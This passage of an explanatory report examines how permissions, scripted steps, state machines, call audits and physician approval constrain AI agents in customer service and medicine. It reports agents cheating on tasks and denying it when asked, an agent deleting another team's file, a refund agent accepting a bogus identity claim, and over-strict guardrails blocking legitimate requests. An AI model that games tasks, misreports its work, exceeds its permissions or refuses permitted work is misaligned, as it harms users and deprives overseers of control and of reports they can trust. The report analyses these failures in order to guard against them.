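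*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating. Clear instructions therefore help, but they don't guarantee compliance.

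Differences between models are also large. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for 20 models range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Neon, from the same developer, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%) and that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

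These rates show that a company can't assume a prompt that works with one model will work with the next. They don't predict how often a bank's agent would skip an identity check, because the scenarios aren't customer conversations. In one scenario, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A permission to delete only its own team's files would have prevented this, whichever model the company used.

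A permission check can log every tool request and refusal, which gives a more reliable record than asking the agent afterwards what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### What permissions can't prevent

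The pharmacy's table controls orders, but the model could still tell a patient that doubling her dose is safe, because a reply requires no tool call. Progent doesn't cover attacks on what an agent writes, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also criticises this limit. In FORGE's AgentDojo test, the few attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final reply, which the software didn't check. Developers can treat a reply as an action and check it before the patient sees it, but deciding whether medical advice is false usually takes another model or a person.

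Setting the right permissions also depends on an accurate record of what has happened. If the lookup returns another patient with the same name and date of birth, the conversation moves to Check and the code gives the model access to the wrong person's prescriptions. Every later check could then pass, because the record number would match throughout. FORGE's formal guarantee likewise holds only if the recorded facts are true and every relevant action passes through the check. FORGE treats a missing approval as no approval, which is the safer error, but it can't detect a false approval in the record.

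Even with accurate records, someone has to write the right rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that in a rule such as "do not share sensitive data", the meaning of "sensitive" depends on context in a way that formal policy languages can't express. A language model can translate a written policy into code, but it may omit a condition or add one. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has a matching rule and that every rule comes from a written requirement.

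Finally, tight rules block unusual but reasonable requests. A patient travelling for two months may need 56 tablets instead of 28. The table has no cell for this, so the model can't order the extra tablets even if it understands her situation. The pharmacy could return the conversation to Approve with the new quantity. If the pharmacist approves the exception, the code then permits exactly that order. If the developers haven't built that route, the patient will have to phone the pharmacy.

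## Salesforce's move from free routing to scripted steps

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, sales and support. Its platform for building agents, Agentforce, at first left most decisions to a language model. The version generally available since February 2026 lets companies define fixed steps in code, much as in the pharmacy example. Salesforce has documented this change in detail, but nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of customers' results with the two versions.

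### How the first Agentforce chose its steps

In the first version of Agentforce, a company divided its agent's work into topics, such as orders and returns, and gave each topic written instructions and a list of actions. Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won’t Get You Predictable AI Agents* describes how the model handled a customer message such as "I have a problem with my order". The model picked the closest topic and then an action, such as looking up the order. The software ran the action and added the result to the conversation, and the model kept picking actions until it had enough information to reply. Even a simple exchange took at least three model calls.

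A company could already hide topics and actions based on stored variables, which is a basic form of phase-specific permission. But it couldn't make one action always follow another, or apply a rule after the agent chose a topic and before it started working on it. It could only ask for these behaviors in the instructions.

Salesforce says these agents took different routes for identical requests, lost information when a conversation strayed, and sent customers back to steps they had already finished. In *Agentforce’s Agent Graph*, Mui, its head of Agentforce engineering, describes a home builder's agent that helps people fill in an inquiry form but can forget the form if someone asks about the weather in Austin. Mui describes a more serious failure in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*. In an internal test, an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified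 email", and a refund agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared to pay.

None of these accounts includes a failure rate. Salesforce says that agents follow emphatic instructions 95% of the time, but it gives no data and doesn't say whether the figure applies to one instruction or a whole conversation.

Journalists have confirmed the change of direction, but not its benefits. The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a marketing executive, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". A spokesperson denied that the company was backtracking. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence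 in LLMs?* that 90% consistency is "not okay" in finance or healthcare. One customer example comes only from a blog, Cygnus Alpha, which says the home-security company Vivint found that its agent sometimes failed to send satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions to send one after every interaction.

### What the script fixes and what the model decides

In the new version, developers describe an agent in Agent Script, a language that mixes code with written instructions. Salesforce's software converts the script into a graph, which an orchestrator runs as a state machine. The orchestrator executes the code directly and calls the model for the written instructions. Topics are now called subagents, although they are still parts of one agent.

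| Element | Fixed by the script | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Stored values, such as an order number or whether the customer has proved her identity | Finding a missing value in what the customer wrote |
| Conditions | If-then rules, such as a transfer limit | Explaining the rule and the customer's options |
| Required actions | Lookups and checks that run every time | Choosing among optional actions |
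| Transitions | Moves to another subagent when a condition holds | Picking a subagent when several are open |

Salesforce's main example is a bank transfer. The transfer action stays hidden until the variable validation_passed is true. Code sets this variable only after checking that both accounts and the amount are present, the amount is within the limit, and the balance covers it. If the balance is too low, code calculates the shortfall and the model delivers the message.

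The transfer takes the account numbers and amount from stored variables. If the model stored $5,000 when the customer meant $500, and the account held enough money, every check would pass. The customer could catch the mistake if asked to confirm the transfer, and Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* lists a setting that requires the customer's confirmation before an action runs.

### A required identity check

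For a required identity check, Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* recommends a rule at the top of the router, the part of the agent that picks a subagent:

```
if @variables.verified == False:
    transition to @subagent.Identity
```

The rest of the check works as it does in Salesforce's *Agentforce Example*, a tutorial for building a support agent. Suppose a customer asks where her order is.

1. The variable "verified" starts as false, so code moves the conversation to the Identity subagent before the model receives her message.
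2. The model asks for her email address in its own words.
3. Code sends a verification code to that address.
4. She types the code, and the model passes it to a validation function. The function returns true, which sets "verified" to true.
5. The router now lets her through to the order subagent. Code looks up her current order, and the model tells her where it is.

If she instead writes that a colleague verified her this morning, the variable stays false and she remains in the Identity subagent. The same happens with the "very verified email".

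The tutorial uses a weaker rule than the one above. It hides the order subagent until "verified" is true but doesn't force the customer into the identity check. Salesforce recommends the forced transition for critical steps because hiding a subagent only removes an option. A model that can't open the order subagent may go on to a task that needs no verification.

Passing the gate may also give a customer access to other people's orders. In the tutorial, the function that finds the current order receives the customer's email address, but the function for past orders receives only an order number, so the script gives it nothing to check the order's owner against. A customer who has verified her own address might be able to read a stranger's order by entering its number. The pharmacy's table avoided this by limiting each lookup to the identified patient. Another weakness is that the function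 that emails the verification code also returns it, and by default an agent retains everything an action returns. Unless the developer hides that output, a customer could try to talk the model into revealing the code.

The placement of the identity check also matters. In Salesforce's pattern, customers must pass the check before they can reach a human representative, so a customer who has lost access to her email can't reach one unless the developer adds an exit to the Identity subagent. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, has the reverse problem. According to the store listing for its add-on *Identity verification for Virtual Agent*, ServiceNow's chatbot transfers anyone to a live representative, so an impostor can ask the representative for a password reset. The add-on checks identity before the transfer.

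ServiceNow also combines fixed steps and agents in a different way. The tools in its *Document verification AI agent* include scripts that fetch a record, list the required documents and start the verification. Each script fixes the work within one step, but doesn't by itself fix the order in which the agent calls its tools. In Salesforce's Agent Script, the script can control that order, and the model works within it. Mui also names OpenAI's AgentKit and the workflows of the voice company ElevenLabs as moves towards more explicit structure.

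### Errors that a script can add

A mistake in a scripted step can repeat every time the script runs. The orchestrator runs the current subagent's script when the customer enters that subagent, after each tool call and whenever she sends another message. In an example from the *Agent Script Reference*, the script emails a verification code on every run if it has the customer's address. Taken literally, the script sends a second code when she types in the first, before the model can check it. If the new code replaces the old one, the correct code she entered will be rejected. To prevent this, the developer has to add a condition that no code has been sent yet.

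Salesforce warns of two other mistakes. An action can run repeatedly if its condition stays true after it runs and the model has no instruction to stop. A check placed after the model's reply may never run, because the orchestrator skips that part of the script when the model shows the customer the result of an action marked for display. Salesforce recommends putting essential checks at the start of the next subagent instead.

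Salesforce also advises developers never to let the model set the variable that opens a gate. However, another guide in its *Agent Script Pattern* series, on long interviews, has the agent evaluate each answer and then set the variable for the next question. This may be unavoidable when an answer is free text, such as an applicant's explanation of a foreign qualification, but the model then controls the gate, as in PolicyGuide.

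### What happened to customers

The clearest before-and-after figure comes from Datasite, which runs a platform for mergers and acquisitions. Salesforce reports that after Datasite adopted Agent Script, the share of support cases that never reached a human rose from the low 60s to an average of 82%, with weekly figures between 81% and 84%. If the starting point was about 62%, the share that reached a human fell by more than half, from about 38% to 18%.

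That is a large change, and it held steady from week to week, so it is unlikely to be a random fluctuation. But Salesforce chose which customer to feature, and Datasite may have improved its help articles or changed other parts of the agent at the same time. A case can also fail to reach human staff because the customer gave up. The figure therefore doesn't show how many problems the agent solved, or how much of the increase came from the script.

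Broader data show no such jump. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) covers businesses that used Agentforce from February 2025 to April 2026, and found that transfers to humans held steady at 32% of conversations. The new version was generally available for at most the last three of those 15 months, and the index doesn't separate businesses that used it from those that didn't. Agents also took on more varied work, with their average number of skills rising from two to six during 2025, so a constant transfer rate on harder requests could be an improvement.

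The index also probably overstates how well Agentforce performs, because it includes only businesses with active agents in every month and so omits companies that tried the product and gave up. Salesforce says agents "consistently solved" seven in ten conversations without human help, but this seems to be simply the 68% of conversations that weren't transferred to a human. Customers in those conversations didn't necessarily get what they needed.

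Other customer stories provide even less evidence about scripts. The jeweller Pandora's agent handles 60% of routine requests at peak times, and Salesforce reports a 10% rise in the company's Net Promoter Score, a measure of how willing customers are to recommend it, but doesn't compare the agent with a freer one. Salesforce also credits Agent Script with making the retailer Kogan.com's complex procedures reliable, but this account, like Observe.AI's count of daily calls, is evidence only of use.

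Independent surveys measure demand for Agentforce, not the quality of its conversations. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reports a survey of Salesforce's partners by the investment bank TD Cowen, in which a third saw strong current interest and 56% expected it later. Morgan's *Why Salesforce Customers ‘Still Aren’t Sold on Agentforce’* reports a survey of technology chiefs by another bank, KeyBanc, in which customers said the product "isn't there yet". Respondents in both surveys also blamed the state of companies' data, which scripted steps cannot fix.

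*The “Intern” in the Machine* reports that Salesforce runs experiments in production to compare different scripts, but it gives no results. Salesforce could produce much better evidence by randomly assigning similar conversations to a scripted or a freer agent, then counting wrongful transactions, unresolved problems and customers who had to contact the company again. The scripted agent would not necessarily do better, since LangGraph's orchestration made conversations worse in Dennis and colleagues' test.

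### Upkeep and the case for freer agents

Some of the strongest arguments for leaving decisions to the model come from Salesforce itself. Mui calls traditional decision trees "a maintenance nightmare" because a new product line can force a company to rewrite rules across many workflows. Trees also fail when a customer phrases a request in a way no designer foresaw. A free-form agent can often handle a new product once someone adds it to the written policy.

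Salesforce's own support agent shows how a fixed rule can be too blunt. When told broadly to be helpful, the agent recommended competitors' software to Salesforce's customers. The company then banned any mention of other companies' products, which made the agent useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the ban with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remembering that the agent represented Salesforce. Responding well required judging why a customer had mentioned a competitor, which the ban did not allow.

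ZenML's *Scaling AI Agents Across Enterprise Sales and Customer Service Operations* describes similar trouble in Salesforce's deployment. Early agents answered "I don't know" 30% of the time, and overly strict guardrails blocked legitimate requests. Salesforce moved from giving agents prescriptive instructions towards giving them goals, but it also cleaned up its data, so we can't tell from the summary which change helped.

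Prompts need upkeep as well. Grant Roberson, who runs Datasite's agent, says in Salesforce's *The Agentforce Guide to Context Engineering* that he used to have "paragraphs of repetitive instructions everywhere" and replaced them with conditions. Developers can also describe a rule in plain language and have Agentforce write the script, much as Kang and colleagues had a model turn policies into graphs. This makes the first draft less work, but someone still has to notice that a policy has changed, find every affected branch and test it. Neither side has published figures for the hours this takes.

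Salesforce recommends free reasoning for open-ended support, low-stakes questions and new products whose procedures are still changing. It also expects companies to loosen their scripts as agents prove reliable. In September 2026 it released software that lets an agent pursue a goal for weeks, as Rijo reports in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (2026). The first agent to use it is Hunter, which a salesperson can ask to rescue deals that may fall through before the end of the quarter. Hunter makes its own plan and works out which steps need the salesperson's approval. Rijo notes that Salesforce didn't explain in its announcement how companies set those approval limits, or what happens if a customer's record changes while a plan is under way.

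## Hospital protocols as state machines, and how calls are audited

Salesforce has published no controlled comparison of scripted and freer agents, but Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul ran a small one in medicine. *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* tested a chatbot for cancer patients who go home with a PICC, a thin tube that runs from a vein in the arm to near the heart and delivers chemotherapy. They have to keep the tube clean, change its dressing and flush it with heparin to prevent clots. Three specialist nurses compared three versions of the chatbot on 43 questions. For 34 of them, most of the nurses preferred the version that ran the hospital's protocol as state machines.

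### Thirty small state machines

Two cancer nurses first wrote the hospital's advice as trees of yes-or-no questions. Lee and colleagues then built 30 state machines, one for each common problem or question, such as a swollen arm, a torn tube or whether the patient may drive. They count 130 states and 72 branches, although their breakdown by topic adds up to at most 116 states and 54 branches. Most of the machines are tiny. The largest they list, for bleeding where the tube enters the skin, has seven states and four branches, and the one for a torn tube gives three messages in a row without branching.

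Suppose a patient writes that she has felt feverish since she flushed her tube. The chatbot would handle her message roughly as follows.

1. The language model names the state machine that fits best and gives its confidence as a number. At 0.8 or above, code starts that machine. Below 0.8, the chatbot instead searches the hospital's patient materials for the three most similar paragraphs, and the model answers from those.
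2. The state machine asks for her temperature, to find out whether it is above 38°C.
3. Code sorts her reply into yes or no. It looks for simple keywords first and calls the model for anything harder to classify, such as "38.4 just now".
4. If the answer is yes, the machine moves to a state that tells her to seek medical care immediately. If it is no, the machine takes the other branch.

A separate model call rewrites each message in friendlier language before the patient sees it. If she replies that she can't find her thermometer, the model may label the answer unclear, in which case the state machine stops and the document search takes over.

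The 38°C branch is fixed, but the model controls much of what leads to it. It chooses the state machine, rates its own confidence in that choice and interprets any reply that the keywords don't resolve. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the model chooses correctly when its confidence is 0.8 or higher. Salesforce advises never letting the model set the variable that opens a gate, which would rule out this design.

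The handling of unclear answers is also debatable. Lee and colleagues chose the document search so that the patient gets a prompt response, but the search takes her out of the protocol before anyone knows whether her fever is urgent. A more cautious chatbot could rephrase the question or refer her to a nurse.

### What the nurses preferred

All three versions used GPT-4o-mini, which Lee and colleagues had fine-tuned on 50 example consultations. The first version had only this training, the second added the document search, and the third added both the document search and the state machines. The nurses, who each had at least ten years of experience with these catheters, read the answers without knowing which version produced them.

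There were nine questions on which the state machines didn't get a majority of the nurses' choices. On six of these, a majority chose one of the simpler versions. No version had a majority on the other three, which concerned how much heparin solution to use, everyday use of the arm, and whether to change a dressing after sweating. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guidelines often have no single correct answer to such questions. The nurses were unanimous on 23 questions and chose the state machines on 20 of them.

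Each nurse also rated each version as a whole from one to five. The version with state machines averaged 4.67 for giving patients specific instructions they could carry out, but only 3.33 for efficiency, below the 4.00 of the version with training alone. With three raters, this efficiency gap is a total of two points, so it is weak evidence by itself.

The nurses' comments support the complaint. One described a long exchange that ended with only contact details. Another noticed that when a patient answered "no" to a question about a symptom, the chatbot told her to contact the hospital, so she might wonder why she hadn't called straight away. Lee and colleagues propose letting the model extract several facts from one message and skip questions the patient has already answered. Someone who opens with "I have a temperature of 38.4" could then go directly to the advice.

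The second version did surprisingly badly, averaging 1.67 for accuracy. Lee and colleagues blame the brief patient materials and a search that had no minimum similarity, so it returned three paragraphs even when none of them answered the question. The third version uses the same search whenever the state machine can't interpret a patient's reply, so those patients depend on the component that did worst in the test. Lee and colleagues also describe a safeguard that recommends a clinic visit if the search finds nothing relevant, but a search that always returns three paragraphs would rarely trigger it.

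No patients took part in the study, so it can't show whether the chatbot prevents infections or whether a frightened patient would answer all its questions. The conditions also favoured the state machines, because the protocol came from the hospital that ran the study and the 43 questions came from patients at the same cancer centre. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was weak, because the state machines produced noticeably longer exchanges.

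The state machines may also have won partly because they included the nurses' decision trees, which the other two versions apparently lacked. A fourth version with all 30 trees in the prompt would have shown how much the enforced order contributed. This is an important omission because the full prompt beat LangGraph's orchestration in Dennis and colleagues' test, and current models follow long instructions much better than GPT-4o-mini does.

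### CLARITY, a triage service with six dialogue states

*CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has talked with far more people. It asks patients on a Russian telehealth platform about their symptoms and directs them to a specialist. Its state machine has six dialogue states.

| State | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| Initialization | CLARITY greets the patient and asks for the main complaint |
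| Information collection | It asks about symptoms and medical history |
| Diagnostic hypothesis and routing | It suggests possible conditions and a specialist for each |
| Moderation | It handles prohibited topics and unsafe requests |
| Emergency | It follows a fixed protocol for urgent cases |
| Free dialogue | The language model answers questions outside the script |

The transitions take their inputs from classifiers, smaller programs that sort text into categories. One estimates whether CLARITY has asked enough questions, another detects when the patient is asking something, and a third checks for emergencies. If a patient asks a question while CLARITY is collecting symptoms, the system can move to Free dialogue instead of treating the question as a failed answer.

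CLARITY's first pilot, in late 2024, had 1,534 consultations. The second had 55,856 dialogues, of which 54.7% ended with a possible diagnosis and a referral. In a survey during the first pilot, 18.2% of users found the consultation fully useful and 54.5% partly useful, while 31% said that CLARITY had asked too few questions. Shaposhnikov and colleagues list premature stopping by the classifier as one possible cause, so a stage may end too early even when the stages run in the correct order.

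CLARITY's first choice of specialist matched an expert's first choice 77% of the time. When each named three specialists, the two lists shared at least one in 96% of cases. This second test is looser because any overlap counts, even if both ranked the shared specialist third. Both figures come from 360 staged chats, not from the patients in the pilots. Half of the chats were between two doctors acting out a case, and half were between CLARITY and an actor.

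Shaposhnikov and colleagues write that CLARITY surpasses human performance in choosing the first specialist, but they give no score for humans on the same chats. They had several experts label every chat, so they could have measured how often the experts agreed with one another. CLARITY's 77% would be impressive if two doctors typically agreed on 70% of cases, but not if they agreed on 90%.

The consultation times are also not directly comparable. CLARITY averaged 2 minutes and 13 seconds, compared with 6 to 7 minutes for a general practitioner, but a practitioner may also examine the patient and write a prescription.

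Once a conversation enters the Emergency state, CLARITY gives the patient clear instructions. In one example, a patient reports high blood pressure, vision problems, and chest pain or a fast heartbeat, and CLARITY tells them to call an ambulance immediately. But the detector that triggers this state recognised only 49% of the emergencies in a test of 682 chats. Shaposhnikov and colleagues estimate that about 7% of conversations are real emergencies. At that rate, in 1,000 conversations the detector would find about 34 emergencies, miss about 36, and raise about 13 false alarms.

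The operators accepted this low detection rate because each alert goes to an on-call doctor and may lead to an ambulance being sent. They rely on a questionnaire about warning signs to catch the remaining cases. Every user sees it, but Shaposhnikov and colleagues give no figures for how well it works. During deployment, CLARITY marked 7.4% of cases as urgent, whereas the test results would predict about 4.8%, so the detector may behave differently with real patients.

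These results don't isolate the effect of the state machine, because Shaposhnikov and colleagues did not run CLARITY's model without it. They compared CLARITY with other medical systems only in a table of plus and minus signs that they assigned themselves. The deployment does show that a state machine that also allows free conversation can handle tens of thousands of dialogues. We don't know whether a free-form agent would have referred more patients correctly or missed fewer emergencies.

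### How to audit a whole call

Neither study checked whether each conversation had met every requirement in the right order. Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues (2026) propose a method for doing so in *All Required, In Order*. They object to the common practice of scoring each reply separately, because a reply can be accurate and polite but still come too early. In their example, an agent correctly states a patient's copayment, the part of the bill that the patient pays, before doing the identity check that US health-privacy rules require. The reply may earn a high score even though the agent has disclosed private information without confirming who is asking.

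Clinicians first divide the conversation into phases, each of which has to establish something, such as the patient's identity or the status of her insurance. For each phase *j*, the auditor records three values:

- *s*ⱼ, the turn at which the phase first started
- *e*ⱼ, the turn at which it was first validly completed
- *v*ⱼ, which is 1 if the phase passed and 0 if it did not

The clinicians also mark critical pairs (*i*, *j*), in which starting phase *j* before phase *i* has finished could cause harm. The call passes only if both of these conditions hold:

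Coverage: *v*ⱼ = 1 for every required phase *j*

Safe order: *e*ᵢ < *s*ⱼ for every critical pair (*i*, *j*) in which phase *j* started

An agent can complete every required phase but in the wrong order, such as by discussing benefits before checking identity, or it can keep the phases in order but skip the last one. The audit uses each phase's earliest start so that a later correction doesn't hide a premature start. If the agent mentions the copayment at turn 1, verifies the caller at turn 5 and repeats the copayment at turn 6, the benefits phase still started at turn 1.

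The required phases can depend on earlier answers. For example, an agent that checks a patient's cover for a drug may need to ask about the copayment only if the insurer places no restrictions on the drug.

Software can do much of the checking. It first looks for reliable markers, such as a fixed phrase or a tool call, then applies simple rules to find where phases finished. A model judge handles only the ambiguous phases, and people review the uncertain or safety-critical ones. Every verdict comes with a short quotation or a pointer to the relevant turn, so a reviewer can check it without reading the whole transcript.

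### A call that covers everything in the wrong order

Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrate the method on a real call in which their own AI agent phoned an insurance company and spoke to a human representative about a patient's cover for two drugs. Every phase passed, but the phases overlapped.

| Phase | Starts at turn | Finishes at turn | What has to finish first | In order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
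| Patient's identity | 45 | 52 | Nothing | Yes |
| Whether the insurance is active | 42 | 81 | Identity, at turn 52 | No |
| Whether the insurer covers the drugs | 82 | 99 | No critical requirement | Yes |
| Restrictions on the drugs | 90 | 101 | Coverage of the drugs, at turn 99 | No |
| Copayment | 102 | 103 | Restrictions, at turn 101 | Yes |
| Representative's name and the date | 104 | 107 | No critical requirement | Yes |

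The call fails because the agent raised the patient's insurance status at turn 42, ten turns before the identity check was complete. Kulkarni and colleagues report this as the only violation. But by their own rule the call has a second, because the agent started on restrictions at turn 90, before it finished checking coverage of the drugs at turn 99. It probably finished with one drug before turning to the other, which is sensible. Recording each drug separately would remove the second violation.

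The first violation may not have harmed anyone either. The agent asked too early, but the insurer disclosed nothing prematurely. Its representative confirmed only at turns 80 and 81 that the insurance was active, well after the agent had supplied the patient's name, date of birth and postcode. The method classifies this call the same way as one in which an agent reveals a copayment to a stranger. The audit can distinguish the two if clinicians define the start of the phase as the first disclosure instead of the first question.

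These problems show why the phase definitions need as much testing as the agent. Kulkarni and colleagues apply their method to only two full conversations, the insurance call and a staged interview about a cough, which passed. They don't measure how many violations the method misses or how often it raises false alarms. They report that reviewers agreed closely on the phases after practising on two or three calls, but this doesn't establish that the definitions are right.

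The method works on a transcript, so an auditor can apply it to a free-form agent as well as a staged one. The telecom audit in the PolicyGuide test checked agents that chose their own steps. A staged system is easier to audit because the orchestrator records when each stage began and ended. The auditor still has to read what the agent said, since a model in the identity stage can ask about insurance without using a tool or changing the stored stage.

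### What a stage log can prove

For the patient with a fever, a log from the catheter chatbot might contain these invented entries.

| Log entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, entered the temperature state | The chatbot reached this step | Whether the reworded question still asked about her temperature now |
| 10:03, reply "37.8 this morning", label "no" | What she wrote and how the software classified it | Whether she measured correctly, and what her temperature is now |
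| 10:03, entered the advice state for "no" | The chatbot took the branch that matches the label | Whether she understood the advice or followed it |

The log is good evidence of the path the software took. If the hospital also stored the protocol version in use, an auditor can confirm that the software took the correct branch for the recorded answer. This is harder with a free-form agent, which may have no defined branch to compare with its decision.

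But the label "no" is only an interpretation. The patient may have taken paracetamol, which lowers a fever, or she may have thought the chatbot was asking about her highest temperature that morning. A recorded "yes" to "Do you understand?" would prove little more. Nurses often ask patients to explain instructions in their own words, which gives better evidence of understanding. A chatbot could do the same, but a person or a model would then have to judge the explanation.

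The log also has to contain the words the patient saw. Lee and colleagues' chatbot rewrites every message, so an entry for the "seek care immediately" state doesn't prove the patient read those words. The model could have softened them to "it may be a good idea to see a doctor soon".

Patients also volunteer information. One might mention a penicillin allergy in her first message, which puts it in the transcript even though the agent never asked about allergies. Kulkarni and colleagues distinguish information that merely appeared from information that the agent asked for and received. A hospital can require the agent to acknowledge volunteered information before the phase counts as complete. The acknowledgment shows that the agent registered the penicillin allergy, but not that the patient has no other allergies.

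If CLARITY's detector misses a heart attack, the log still looks correct because it shows a greeting, a series of questions and a referral, all in a permitted order. Unless a physician notices the error before the advice goes out, the only way to discover it is to compare the log with what later happened to the patient. Shaposhnikov and colleagues did not follow patients' outcomes, partly because of privacy rules.

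### The European Union's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but it does not require them to work in stages. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, so it leaves open which events a medical chatbot should record.

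A free-form agent could therefore meet the requirement by storing all its messages and tool calls. Storing only the names of a staged chatbot's stages might not be enough, because nobody could tell from them whether the chatbot had given dangerous advice.

Companies that develop high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals. Other laws can set different periods, and the system's purpose may call for a longer one. These organisations must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities.

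These duties do not apply yet. The Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

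The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) summarises what they mean for medicine:

- Medical-device software that needs an outside assessment is high-risk under Annex I. This could include a catheter chatbot that advises individual patients.
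- Systems for the triage of emergency patients are high-risk under Annex III, and a chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis could be too.
- Tools that only manage medical appointments are not high-risk emergency triage.

A system that falls into both of the first two groups is subject to both sets of obligations. The draft also classifies several connected AI systems as one, so a single high-risk module can make the whole system high-risk. If a European hospital added an emergency detector like CLARITY's to an appointment service, it might have to keep logs for the entire service. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version may differ.

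Along with the postponement, the European Union gained the option to limit some of the Act's requirements for products such as medical devices, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It can limit the duty to build logging into a system and the developer's duty to keep the logs, but not the hospital's duty to keep them. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

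The other exception covers systems on the market before the new dates. The high-risk rules apply to them only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that starts using an emergency triage chatbot in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without coming under the Act's logging duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

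## Medical history-taking with a physician's approval

Google's g-AMIE, released as a research system in July 2025, requires a physician to approve every diagnosis and treatment plan before the patient sees it. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's medical chatbot, and the "g" stands for "guardrailed". g-AMIE questions the patient, then drafts a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient, and the physician decides what to send. The physician can therefore stop dangerous advice before the patient reads it, whereas a review of the chatbot's logs would find it only afterwards.

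*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested the system with actors playing patients. The system took fuller histories and proposed better diagnoses than clinicians working under the same rule. But the physicians who reviewed its drafts worsened the diagnoses more often than they improved them.

### How g-AMIE takes a history

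The conversation has three phases. In each one, the model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) receives different instructions, along with the transcript and a running summary of what the patient has reported.

| Phase | What g-AMIE does | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| History | Asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses and personal circumstances | Enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses, or a turn limit |
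| Testing the candidates | Updates the list after each answer and asks questions that could tell the diagnoses apart | High confidence in a refined diagnosis, or a turn limit |
| Summary and close | Summarises the answers, asks the patient to correct them and invites questions | g-AMIE tells her that a physician will receive the transcript |

Suppose a woman writes that her stomach hurts after meals. g-AMIE asks where the pain is, when it began and which medicines she takes. Its list of possible causes might now include gallstones and a stomach ulcer, so it asks whether the pain spreads to her right shoulder and whether eating ever relieves it. It then summarises her answers, and she corrects the date the pain began.

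The gates between these phases are weak because they depend on the model's own assessment of whether it has enough information or confidence. Only the turn limit is independent of that assessment. Confidence may also be a poor test of when to move on. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of a newer version of AMIE during conversations with real patients and found that its confidence rose as the conversations went on, whether or not its diagnosis was right.

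g-AMIE has stricter controls on what the patient can read. The model's instructions forbid individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis of this patient or a recommendation tailored to her, such as a test, a medicine, a lifestyle change or a referral. They didn't consider instructions sufficient, because a worried patient may press for an answer and a model trained to be helpful may give one. A separate guardrail therefore screens every reply before it goes out. If it detects advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times so that the patient doesn't wait too long. This limit means that the guardrail can't guarantee a reply without advice.

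To test the guardrail, Vedadi and colleagues had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. All three students agreed on only 80% of the turns, so the researchers used the average labels of the two who agreed most. The guardrail matched those labels about 96% of the time. The researchers don't say how much of the remaining 4% was missed advice and how much was false alarms. They also used the same conversations to compare prompts, so the figure for the prompt they chose may be somewhat too high.

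After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard type of medical note. Its four sections cover what the patient reports (Subjective), measurements and test results (Objective), the likely diagnoses (Assessment) and the next steps (Plan). The physician sees this note beside the full transcript and a draft message to the patient. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

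Giving the physician the transcript along with the note is useful because summaries can be wrong. GPT-5 repeated a customer's false claim to be a Gold member in its summary, and g-AMIE's notes also contain mistakes. One note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and listed the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A physician who checked the transcript could see that the patient had reported it.

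### Sixty scenarios with patient actors

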